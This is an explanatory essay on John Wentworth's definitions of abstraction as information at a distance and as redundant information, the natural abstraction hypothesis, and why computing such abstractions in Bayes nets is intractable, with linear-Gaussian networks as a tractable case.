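# Redundant information and information at a distance: two definitions of abstraction and the cost of computing them

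## Abstraction as the information that matters far away (2020 to early 2021)

An abstraction, in science and everyday thought, describes a system of many parts by a few quantities, such as the temperature of a gas, the rotation speed of a gear, or the position of a chair. Since 2020 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), has been trying to define such quantities mathematically and to compute them from a detailed description of the system. He has proposed two definitions. The older one defines the abstraction of a system as the information about it that matters far away, since most of what goes on inside a system makes no difference to anything distant.

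His clearest example, from *Anatomy of a Gear* (2020), is a gear turning in a gearbox. Even a tiny patch of the metal contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, and it takes 3n numbers to describe the velocities of n atoms. Neighbouring atoms move in correlated ways, but the correlation usually falls off over a short distance, so most of the detail in one patch is almost no help in predicting the motions in a patch across the gear. The exception is the average motion of the patch's atoms, which gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, and therefore of the average motion in every other patch and in the other gears of the box. The information in the 3n numbers that matters elsewhere can therefore be summarized in one number.

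A gas in a sealed box is a similar example, except that the distance is in time. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but to predict the gas an hour from now it is enough to know its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Similarly, a chair consists of a huge number of small patches of wood, each with its own state, but someone who wants to know how the chair will move when pushed needs only its overall position, orientation and motion. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that six numbers specify a water bottle's position and orientation, and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the lid adds a few more.

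### Some notions from probability

The definition uses several ideas from probability and information theory, and one toy system can illustrate them all. Three fair coins lie in a closed room, where a counter shows how many landed heads. A lamp in another building is wired to the counter so that it lights with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 when the counter shows 0, 1, 2 or 3.

A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. For the coins and the lamp, it is a list of sixteen numbers, because each of the eight coin patterns can occur with the lamp on or off. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. The coins and the lamp are conditionally independent given the counter, because looking at the coins does not help someone who has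 read the counter predict the lamp.

A *Bayes net* is a graph that represents a joint distribution as a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. Here arrows run from each coin to the counter and from the counter to the lamp. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. In this system, the counter alone is a Markov blanket around the coins.

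*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. One fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and three have 3 bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The lamp is on half the time overall, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the coins reduces that to about 0.69 bits on average, so the mutual information between coins and lamp is about 0.31 bits.

The last concept is the *summary*, a function of some variables that keeps all the information they hold about a chosen target. The number of heads is a summary of the coins with the lamp as target, because it has the same 0.31 bits of mutual information with the lamp as the full pattern does. The first coin alone has only 0.08 bits, so it is not a summary. The number of heads also takes less space to store than the full pattern, with an entropy of about 1.81 bits instead of 3. The missing 1.19 bits describe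 the order in which the heads and tails fell, which is irrelevant to the lamp.

Statisticians have long used summaries of this kind, which they call sufficient statistics. According to the online notebook *Sufficient Statistics*, R. A. Fisher noticed the property in 1920 and named it in 1922, and Jerzy Neyman refined it in the 1930s. Fisher's target was an unknown parameter of a statistical model. In a variant called predictive sufficiency, the target is future observations, which is closer to Wentworth's idea. The link to physics is also old. In a 1962 paper listed in the same notebook, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot treated quantities such as the energy of a system as sufficient statistics for their counterparts, such as its temperature. Wentworth added the proposal that the same construction, with far-away things as the target, covers gears, chairs and most of the other concepts people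 use.

### The definition and its smallest summary

Let X stand for the low-level variables of one part of the world, and write P[Y | X] for the probabilities of the variables Y given the values of X. Then f(X) is an abstraction of X if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every Y far from X,

and f keeps no more information about X than this equation requires. Anyone who wants to predict far-away things can throw X away and keep f(X) without predicting any worse. For the gear, X is the motion of all the atoms in a patch and f(X) is the rotation speed.

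Wentworth reached this definition through a more general construction in *Public Static* (June 2020). It starts with a low-level model and a set of "queries", the things somebody might want to know, and builds a high-level model by keeping exactly the information relevant to those queries. For an ideal gas, the low-level model contains all the molecules, the forces between them and a probability distribution over their initial arrangement. When the queries are about things far away, the information kept is information at a distance.

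"Far" needs a definition, and distance in metres does not always work. In the slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable has a given set of nearby variables. Wentworth gave a more physical version in his AXRP interview. He pictures the world as a large causal graph containing Markov blankets nested like spheres, where anything inside a sphere can affect things outside only through the sphere itself. Distance increases as one moves outward through the layers. Filan objected that the spheres could be close together or far apart, so one could not tell three units of distance from ten. Wentworth agreed; the construction defines "far away" in the limit but does not measure finite distances.

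The layers can also run in different directions, and different information may survive along each. Filan's example was a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Distant listeners in the two beams need different summaries of the house, and a distant listener outside both beams needs neither. An abstraction of a part of the world, in this sense, therefore depends on where "far" is, unless f has to serve every direction, in which case it must include both broadcasts.

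The definition asks for the least possible information, and only one answer satisfies it, up to relabelling. The argument uses the function g that sends each value x to the distribution P[Y | X = x], where Y is now the complete set of far-away variables. In the toy system, g sends a coin pattern to the lamp's chance of lighting, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

This g is a summary of X that keeps all of X's information about Y. Suppose an observer knows only that g(X) equals a distribution p. Every x that could have produced p gives the same prediction for Y, namely p, so the observer's average over those x is also p.

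The summary g is also the smallest one. Suppose another function f satisfies the equation and sends two values x and x′ to the same result. Predictions from f are then the same for both. Since predictions from f equal predictions from X, P[Y | X = x] and P[Y | X = x′] are the same distribution, so g also sends x and x′ to the same result. Hence g merges every pair of values that f merges, and perhaps more. This means g(X) can be computed from any such f(X), so no valid summary contains less information than g(X). (If f is equally small, the two are relabellings of each other, as the number of heads is a relabelling of the lamp's chances.) Statisticians call such a summary a minimal sufficient statistic.

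A smallest summary always exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is short. Whether real systems have short summaries depends on how the physical world works. If every detail of X affected something far away, g would keep every detail, and the "abstraction" of X would be no simpler than X itself.

Whether a short summary of an object suffices also depends on which questions one asks. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth notes that the sound a solid object makes when struck depends on the vibrations of all its little parts, so its position and motion are no longer enough. A rope in a pulley has a short description, but the flapping of a cloth mostly does not. A handful of concentrations, together with temperature and pressure, describes a well-stirred chemical solution, but a layer of oil on water also requires the concentrations in separate small regions. Some objects have a short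 summary because engineers designed them that way. For example, the current through a resistor depends only on the voltage and one fixed resistance, whether or not the resistor is upside down or slightly warm. Wentworth claims that, for ordinary objects, a few numbers answer a very broad range of questions, though not necessarily all, about things not too close by.

### How noise and chaos erase detail

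In the gear example, information about the atomic detail is lost over distance because the variables between X and Y have uncertainties of their own.

Two coins show the mechanism in its barest form. Someone flips both in secret and announces only whether they match. The announcement depends on the first coin, and yet a listener who hears it still gives that coin even odds of heads, because the second coin is unknown and scrambles the message. Had the listener seen the second coin, the first would have been plain at once. The uncertainty in the go-between does the erasing. (This is also why Y has to be the full set of far-away variables taken together: the announcement alone carries no information about the first coin, and neither does the second coin alone, but the pair of them settles it.)

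Chaos lets a tiny uncertainty have the same effect. Suppose billiard balls of radius R sit in a row at spacing L, and the first is struck at a small angle off the line. It hits the second ball off-centre, so the second ball's angular error is roughly L/2R times as large. Each later collision multiplies the error by L/2R again. With the balls ten diameters apart, the factor is about ten, so an aiming error of a thousandth of a degree becomes ten degrees after four collisions. Each extra decimal place of accuracy in the aim extends the useful forecast by one collision.

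Molecules in a box behave much like these balls. Wentworth worked out what follows from this in several posts, which he summarized in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the announcement of a research project. If the balls bounce perfectly elastically, collisions pass energy from one to another without changing the total. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay the same. The motion does not amplify an observer's initial uncertainty about these three quantities, but it amplifies uncertainty about everything else until the observer knows nothing useful about any given ball's position or speed. Only the energy, particle number and volume remain useful for long-range prediction. Temperature and pressure, together with the volume, carry the same information, and the ideal gas law relates these quantities.

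A frictionless gas obeying deterministic laws loses no information, because its exact state now determines its exact state an hour from now. If Y is the exact later state, the definition would therefore make f keep everything about X, not just the three-number summary. Wentworth resolves this problem in a later note, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, by looking at digits. An exact position is a real number with infinitely many digits, and any measurement supplies only the first few. As the balls collide, digits further and further back come to determine the large-scale behaviour. The observer's initial knowledge is still there in principle, but it has turned into knowledge about combinations of leading and far-back digits. That knowledge is almost useless for predicting the leading digits alone, just as knowing that two coins match doesn't tell you how either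 one landed.

The equation in the definition thus holds for the gas only approximately, and only for observers whose measurements have limited precision. In practice, the abstraction depends little on who is observing, because errors grow exponentially. A vastly more precise instrument delays the loss of detail by only a modest number of collisions, after which its user can predict only the same three quantities as everyone else. Wentworth makes the point with a superintelligence, which would also have to measure the gas with finite precision and would also end up tracking its energy.

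A calculation in the same note is meant to show that this sensitivity is normal. Suppose a function has a million input bits and one output bit, and a coin flip sets its output for each possible input. Someone knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits. The 50 unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about 10¹⁵, each with its own coin-flip output. The share of ones among these outputs typically differs from half by only about one part in a hundred million, so the person has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output, despite knowing 999,950 of the input bits. Almost all functions with many inputs behave this way. Functions that stay predictable when a few inputs are missing, such as one that returns the total energy, are unusual.

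The laws of physics are not random draws from the set of all functions, so the calculation is an analogy for the gas and proves nothing about it. But it changes what needs explaining, from why detail disappears to which quantities survive, and the note offers no general method for finding those quantities. Besides chaos, noise along the way also wipes out detail, for instance in the metal between two distant parts of a gear, so the account applies to distance in space as well as in time.

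Under Wentworth's second definition, an abstraction is the information that many parts of a system carry at once. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) calls this the Redundant Information Hypothesis. Wentworth later made the definition precise through resampling, which means repeatedly redrawing one variable given all the others. The energy of an isolated gas also fits this definition, because one can calculate it from the state of the gas at any single time, as in an example from *Natural Latents*.

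### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth attached a much larger claim to this mathematics about gases. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he conjectured that many physical systems have short summaries of the information that matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many quite different minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. He divided the hypothesis into three sub-claims.

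*Abstractability* is the claim that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Wentworth's informal evidence is the success of science. He imagines early scientists studying a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect its speed, even the phase of the moon, yet the scientists get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen variables. In his Topos Institute talk slides, he argues that something like this must hold quite often for science to work as it does. The argument gives some support to the claim that abstractability holds often, but much less to the claim that it holds for most physical systems, because scientists gravitate towards systems in which a dozen variables are enough.

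The second sub-claim, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. This does not follow from the first, because a short summary could exist and match no human word. Wentworth argued for it in the AXRP interview by considering how children learn words. An image of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of sorting images into "apple" and "not apple", and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2ⁿ labelled examples. For a picture, n is in the millions, yet a small child needs only one or two examples. Children must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings. Natural abstractions would explain that list, but inborn habits of perception shared by all humans would speed up learning just as well. Those habits need not correspond to information at a distance, and an artificial mind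 would not necessarily share them.

The last sub-claim, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regarded it as more mathematical than the other two and as something to establish with theorems, though he said he was not yet sure what the theorems should be. Because the smallest summary is unique, two minds that predict the same far-away things perfectly and store as little as possible must store the same information. This only partly supports convergence, since real minds neither predict perfectly nor store as little as possible. Many summaries will be too large for a given mind to hold, and a mind that has to cut further will presumably cut whatever matters least to its own aims, so two minds with different aims may keep different information.

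Wentworth himself supplied a counterexample to the simplest version of convergence. A system can behave optimally while encrypting all its inputs and decrypting its outputs, which makes its interior look like noise. Good performance alone therefore does not guarantee that a mind represents natural abstractions in any recognizable form. He expects the pressure to do so to come from training or evolution favouring solutions that still work when the data or the system's own parameters change a little. Filan mentioned that neural networks can memorize random images with random labels, but take somewhat longer to do so than to learn real images. This is suggestive at most, since many other theories would also predict that networks learn noise slowly.

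AI alignment motivated the project. People care about trees, cars and other people, not directly about the quantum states of the matter that makes them up. Anyone who wants to specify human values for a machine must therefore first be able to define such things in terms the machine shares. If the hypothesis is true, machines will tend to learn human concepts anyway, and researchers can state those concepts precisely.

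Wentworth proposed a kind of experiment for each sub-claim. To test abstractability, one would run a reasonably detailed simulation of something realistic, compute the information at a distance and check whether it is small. To test human-compatibility, one would check whether people recognize that information. To test convergence, one would train an AI system in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known and look for them inside the trained system. He hoped to repeat this cycle many times with various learning systems and environments, using the results to formulate theorems and the theorems to design new experiments. The final product would be what he called an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that could take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard format. Applying it to the real world would test whether people recognize the abstractions it returns.

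A reader who later reviewed the announcement on the forum where it appeared complained that it didn't make clear what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair for human-compatibility, which is judged by someone looking at a list of functions and deciding whether they seem familiar. Abstractability is easier to test because the size of a summary can be measured. If the summary in a realistic simulation were nearly as large as the system, that would count against the claim.

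Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the work, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he described the first big milestone as a program that takes a low-level simulation of a system and outputs its natural abstractions. The first two experiments could not start without such a program. The obvious way to write one, evaluating P[Y | X] directly, is computationally infeasible for any system of realistic size, so he set out to find practical algorithms before running any of the tests.

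## Why direct computation is intractable

Working directly with P[Y | X] is hard for four reasons. The table of probabilities can be too large to store. Computing a single entry requires summing over every possible state of the variables between X and Y. Even someone who has all the probabilities must still search for the summary f and decide which parts of the world count as far away. Finally, without a model of the system, the probabilities must be estimated from samples, which has its own limits.

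### Storing the probabilities

Wentworth illustrated the storage problem with a chair in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. If we divide the wood into n small patches, each with k possible states, the table of their joint distribution has kⁿ entries. With k = 10, a chunk X of 20 patches in one leg has 10²⁰ possible states, as does a chunk Y of 20 patches in the backrest, so the table for P[Y | X] needs 10⁴⁰ entries. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would take more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe to fill it. Adding one patch to each chunk would make the table a hundred times larger.

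Studying only very small systems, whose tables fit in memory, doesn't help much because, as Wentworth pointed out, abstraction is about large systems with many variables.

A Bayes net avoids the giant table by storing a small one for each variable, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. If each of the 40 patches has at most three direct causes, each small table has at most 10⁴ entries and the whole network has at most 400,000. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* states that, in many interesting cases, such a network reduces the size of the description from exponential in the number of variables to linear.

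However, each small table relates a patch only to its direct causes. P[Y | X] relates patches at opposite ends of the chair, so no table contains it and a program has to derive it.

### Summing over everything in between

Let Z stand for the variables between X and Y. Then

P[Y | X] = Σ P[z | X] · P[Y | X, z],

where the sum has one term for each combination z of values of Z. With 1,000 patches of wood between the leg and the backrest, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. When the variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral over 1,000 dimensions. Wentworth calls the variables in Z "noise" variables, and in his 2021 posts he described evaluating such integrals as #P-hard in one place and #P-complete in another.

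In computational complexity theory, NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

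#P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments make a formula true. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, recount the two classic results. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the solutions of a formula is as hard as any problem in #P. Ten years later Seinosuke Toda showed that a machine able to solve #P problems in a single step could efficiently solve everything in NP and in a whole hierarchy of harder classes above it. A #P-complete problem is #P-hard and also belongs to #P. A probability is a fraction and not a count, so "#P-hard" is the more exact label for Wentworth's integrals.

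A network of coins shows where the hardness comes from. Toss N fair coins Z, and let φ be a logical formula about them in which heads counts as true. Let X be one more coin, and define

Y = X AND φ(Z).

If X lands tails, Y is always 0. If X lands heads, Y is 1 exactly when the other coins satisfy the formula. For example, take three coins and the formula (Z₁ OR Z₂) AND (Z₂ OR Z₃). All four patterns with Z₂ heads satisfy it, and so does the pattern in which only Z₁ and Z₃ are heads. That makes five patterns out of eight, so P[Y = 1 | X = 1] is 5/8. In general,

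P[Y = 1 | X = 1] = s / 2ᴺ,

where s is the number of solutions of φ.

The Bayes net for this system is small. Each AND, OR or NOT in the formula becomes a variable determined by at most two direct causes, so its table is tiny, and the number of variables grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. Multiplying P[Y | X] by 2ᴺ gives s, the number of solutions, so a method that efficiently evaluated P[Y | X] in every Bayes net could also efficiently count the solutions of any formula. Evaluating P[Y | X] is therefore #P-hard.

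Deciding whether X matters to Y at all is also hard. If φ has no solution, Y is always 0 and the smallest summary of X is a constant, but if φ has even one solution, the summary has to keep X. A method that could always tell these cases apart efficiently could therefore solve satisfiability efficiently. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2023) cites a closely related result: it is NP-hard to decide whether two Bayes nets represent the same distribution, even if no variable in either has more than two direct causes. Finding the smallest summary requires the same kind of decision, because the summary merges two values of X exactly when they lead to the same distribution for Y.

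Computing how much X matters can be hard even when it is easy to tell that X matters. The three-coin formula contains no NOT, so setting every coin to heads satisfies it. The same is true of every formula built only from AND and OR, so X obviously matters for these formulas. But Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting their solutions is intractable, even when the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times.

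Computer scientists call evaluating conditional probabilities in a Bayes net *inference*, and they knew it was hard long before Wentworth's project. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the first proof to a 1990 paper by Gregory Cooper, who showed that exact inference is NP-hard by encoding satisfiability in a Bayes net. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the 1996 journal version of Roth's paper for the stronger result that exact inference is #P-hard. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that even finding the single most probable combination of values (the "MAP" of the title) is NP-hard, including for networks whose description grows only linearly with the number of variables.

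### Approximate answers

Nobody needs an exact answer in the coin example. If φ has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, X changes the probability of Y by less than 10⁻³⁰, so a person predicting Y can ignore X.

*Forward sampling* gives an approximate answer with little computation. Each run sets X to heads, tosses the other coins, works through the gates in order and records Y. The estimate is the average of Y over M runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Mε²), so about 26,500 runs bring it within 0.01 of the truth with 99% probability. Adding coins makes each run longer but doesn't change the number of runs needed.

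The method works because the permitted error stays fixed as the formula grows. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that counting the solutions of a formula with n variables is still #P-complete if the answer may be off by up to 2^(n/2 − 2). For n = 100 this allows a miscount of about 280 trillion, which is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all 2^100 patterns. Accuracy to one part in a hundred takes little computation, but much more is needed when the accuracy has to improve exponentially with the size of the formula.

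An error of 0.01 is also too large to be useful for the chair. The 20 patches of Y have 10²⁰ possible joint states, whose probabilities average 10⁻²⁰, so an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of nearly all of them. A useful estimate has to be accurate relative to the size of the probability. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) explains that the number of runs this takes is inversely proportional to the probability. The paper adds that it is NP-hard even to tell whether the required number is finite, since that depends on whether the probability is above zero.

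Forward sampling also runs only from causes to effects. To estimate the probability of a cause given an observed effect, one must discard every run in which the effect came out differently, which is almost every run if the observation is rare.

An alarm makes this concrete. It depends on a hidden fair coin W and on the N coins from before. If W lands heads, the alarm rings when the N coins satisfy φ. If W lands tails, it rings only when all N coins land heads, which is one pattern out of 2ᴺ. The two sides of W are equally likely, so for someone who hears the alarm,

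P[W = heads | alarm] = s / (s + 1),

where s is again the number of solutions. This is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one or more. An estimate within 0.2 of the truth would settle which, so even a crude approximation solves satisfiability. In the terms of Wentworth's definition, the alarm is X and the coin W is the far-away variable. Forward sampling fails here because with 100 coins and one solution the alarm rings about once in 10³⁰ runs.

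A small change makes the gap wider still. If the tails route also requires seven extra coins to land heads, the probability is either 0 or at least 128/129. Any estimate with an error of at most 0.49 then gives the answer away. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* states the general result, which is that estimating a conditional probability to within any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. (An error of 0.5 takes no work, because the answer "0.5" always achieves it.)

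According to Huggins, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard, whether the error is absolute or relative. Randomized methods can't approximate efficiently either, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized solution, which few experts believe. Sampling has the same problem with the chair as with the alarm. The patches of X are effects as well as causes, so a sampler has to generate whole chairs and keep only those in which all 20 patches match the observed state. If the 10²⁰ states were about equally likely, about one run in 10²⁰ would match.

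Networks without extreme conditional probabilities are an exception, and in 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an efficient randomized method for them. Huggins describes the condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable can give to a value as its direct causes change. The gates in the coin example violate this as badly as possible, since their probabilities are 0 and 1. If an alarm rang at least 1% of the time whatever the coins did, at least one forward sampling run in a hundred would be usable on average. But with twenty separate observations, each with a probability of 1%, a matching run can still be as rare as one in 10⁴⁰.

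Dagum and Chavez found another tractable class, in which the variables depend only weakly on one another. They give each variable a factor, which is 1 if the variable does not depend on any unobserved cause and grows with the strength of that dependence. The running time of their method is proportional to the fourth power of the product of these factors. If the product is 1,000 in a network of 1,000 variables, the average factor is only about 1.007, but the fourth power of the product is already a trillion. Patches of wood that pass on the motion of a whole chair depend on their neighbours far more strongly than a factor of 1.007 allows.

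Huggins concludes from the 1997 result that deterministic relationships make efficient inference difficult. This is a problem for Wentworth because exact relationships, such as the conservation of energy in an isolated gas, occur in the systems that abstract best.

### What locality saves

A variable in a physical system mostly interacts with its neighbours, and a program can use this to avoid much of the sum. The simplest case is a chain, in which X affects Z₁, Z₁ affects Z₂, and so on through 1,000 patches to Y. Written out in full, the sum has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. But Z₁ influences the rest only through Z₂, so the program can deal with it first and replace two tables by one:

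P[Z₂ | X] = Σ P[z₁ | X] · P[Z₂ | z₁].

The result is a 10-by-10 table, and each of its 100 entries takes ten multiplications. The program then removes Z₂ in the same way, then Z₃, and so on until only X and Y remain. This method, called variable elimination, takes about a million multiplications in total, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

This method helps much less with a sheet of material. Suppose the patches form a square grid of side L, and the program sweeps across it column by column. The patches in the current column are all linked with each other, directly or through patches that the program has already removed, so it has to store a joint distribution over the whole column, with 10ᴸ entries. For a 100 by 100 grid, that is 10¹⁰⁰ entries, which is far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of the full grid but still too many to store. In a solid cube of side 100, the program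 has to store a joint distribution over a slice of 10,000 patches.

*Treewidth* is the general measure of this cost. It is defined on the undirected graph made by dropping the directions of the arrows in the Bayes net and linking any two variables that share a direct effect. The variables are placed in overlapping groups, and the groups are connected in a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given variable must form a connected piece of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. For a chain, each group is a pair of neighbours and the treewidth is 1. For a square grid, it is about the side length. Given an arrangement of width w, variable elimination on n variables with k states each takes time of order n·kʷ, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues state.

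In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) looked for another feature of a graph that might make inference easy even when the treewidth is large, and found none. They considered any family of planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn flat without crossing links) whose treewidth grows without limit. Under a slightly stronger version of the standard assumption that some NP problems have no efficient solution, no method can perform inference on the whole family in time polynomial in the treewidth, even when the variables have only two states. For nonplanar graphs, their proof also relied on a then unproved hypothesis about grids.

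The argument starts from the fact that inference on planar graphs is hard in general. Every planar graph can be obtained from a large enough grid by deleting some links and merging some neighbours, and a suitable choice of probabilities has the same effect as these operations. A factor that is the same for all values cancels a link, and a factor that forces two neighbours to be equal merges them. A large grid can be obtained in the same way from any planar graph of large treewidth, so a fast inference method for these graphs would solve the original hard problem too.

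*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) states that, under widely believed assumptions, any method with provably good results must take time exponential in the treewidth. Fitting a network of low treewidth to the system from the outset is also difficult, because finding the best such network is NP-hard.

### Searching for the summary

Even if a program can compute P[Y | X = x] for any x, it still has to construct the summary by merging the values of X that give the same distribution over Y. With 20 patches, it must go through 10²⁰ values.

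Each comparison can also take a lot of computation. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Computing it exactly is #P-complete even when both distributions treat all their variables as independent, which makes inference trivial. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found an efficient randomized approximation for two Bayes nets on the same graph, provided its treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables. Their method compares the distributions over all the network's variables, but a program looking for a summary needs to compare only the predictions for Y, which may be the same even when the distributions over the variables in between differ.

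In a real system, two values of X almost never give exactly the same predictions. Someone then has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and the uniqueness theorem no longer determines which values to merge. Trying every grouping is infeasible, because 10²⁰ values can be divided into just two groups in about 2^(10²⁰) ways.

A program must also search over the directions that count as "far away" from X. In the 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth listed this as an open problem, because there are an enormous number of possible sequences of nested Markov blankets, each leading away from X in its own direction. Even a flat sheet of 100 by 100 patches has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ boundaries that run between opposite corners in steps to the right or upwards, and the patches along any of them separate the two sides. Wentworth hoped that a single compact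 formula would cover all the directions. If most directions preserve the same few features, as they do for the rotation of a gear, a program could examine only a handful of them, but its designer would have to know in advance that the features were the same.

### Worst cases and ordinary systems

These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is efficient for every Bayes net, but not one that is efficient for nearly all the networks people want to use. Wentworth made this qualification in 2021. He took the hardness to mean that the project needed heuristics and approximations from the start, not that the computation was usually intractable in practice. In the announcement of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he asked only for algorithms that cover a reasonable variety of realistic systems, without being fully general or arbitrarily precise. The computation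 is easy for some systems, such as those where every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise, because ordinary matrix operations replace the integrals.

Experience with logical formulas partly supports his view. Modern satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice, even though satisfiability is the standard example of a hard problem. Chakraborty and colleagues report that methods built on these solvers can estimate the number of solutions, with guarantees on the relative error, for formulas with almost a million variables. Other approximations have done well in experiments, even though in the worst case they take as much computation as exact counting. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the users of these approximations may not have needed reliable guarantees, or may have had problems from an easier class, and they call for more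 research into which explanation is correct.

Sparse connections alone do not make inference in a network easy. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) finds that networks with randomly placed links lose bounded treewidth while they are still quite sparse. Bounded treewidth is one guarantee of fast inference, but inference in a typical network may still be fast without it. Random links are also a poor model of wood, in which patches touch only their neighbours, but a square grid links only neighbours and its treewidth is still large. If inference about a chair is easy, that must depend on the chair's particular probabilities and not just on the shape of its graph.

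A program sweeping across a grid has to carry the full distribution of a column only because any detail of the column might matter further on. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that a few numbers may summarize everything that matters further on. If so, the program could carry those numbers and discard the rest, but it would need to have the summary already to avoid the computation required to find it.

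Wentworth's other qualification, in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that human brains represent all the abstractions of everyday life without using exponentially large amounts of space, so more efficient data structures presumably exist. This is a good argument that short representations exist for the concepts people have. It is weaker evidence that a program can derive them from a low-level model, because people learn about chairs by seeing and moving them, not by summing over the states of the wood. Even with a short representation, such as a Bayes net, answering questions can be intractable. Wentworth needed a compact representation that a program could find without computing the sum first.

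## Linear-Gaussian networks, and why chaos ended that approach (2021)

A program can skip the sum over the variables in between when the Bayes net is *linear-Gaussian*, meaning every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent, normally distributed noise. Wentworth began with such networks in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021). He expected them to approximate any system with smooth dynamics and little uncertainty. His example was a solid object in a heat bath, whose small chunks push and pull on each other elastically while thermal noise jostles them.

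### Covariance rank as the size of the summary

The variables of a linear-Gaussian network have a joint normal distribution, which their means and covariances determine completely. (The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means.) A network of n variables has n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or about n²/2 numbers in all. If the state of each patch in the chair is a normally distributed real number, 860 numbers describe the two chunks of 20 patches, instead of a table with 10⁴⁰ entries. A program can remove the patches in between without summing, by deleting their rows and columns from the table of covariances.

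The covariances in the table come from one matrix calculation, (I − W)⁻ᵀ D (I − W)⁻¹, where W holds the weights on the arrows, D holds the noise variances and I is the identity matrix. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2008) gives this formula. For n variables, the calculation takes at most on the order of n³ multiplications.

To find the smallest summary, suppose all the means are zero. Let K be the table of covariances among the variables of X, and let C be the table of covariances between Y and X, with one row for each variable of Y. Given X = x, the far-away variables Y have a normal distribution with mean

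C K⁻¹ x

and a spread that is the same for every x. Two values of X therefore lead to the same prediction exactly when they give the same C K⁻¹ x, so this vector is the smallest summary of X. It has as many components as Y has variables, but some of them may be combinations of others. The number of independent components is the *rank* of C, which is the largest number of its rows that one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the rest. If the rank is 3, three numbers carry everything in X that is relevant to Y, however many variables X has.

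A network of five variables is small enough to work through by hand. X₁ and X₂ are independent and have variance 1, and the rest follow from them:

M = X₁ + 2X₂ + noise

Y₁ = M + noise

Y₂ = 3M + noise

To get the covariance of X₁ and Y₂, multiply the weights along the path from one to the other, which gives 1 × 3 = 3. The full table C is

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Y₂ | 3 | 6 |

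The second row is three times the first, so the rank is 1. The summary is the single number X₁ + 2X₂, which is the best prediction of Y₁ and a third of the best prediction of Y₂. The values X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 0 lead to the same predictions as X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, because the summary is 4 in both cases.

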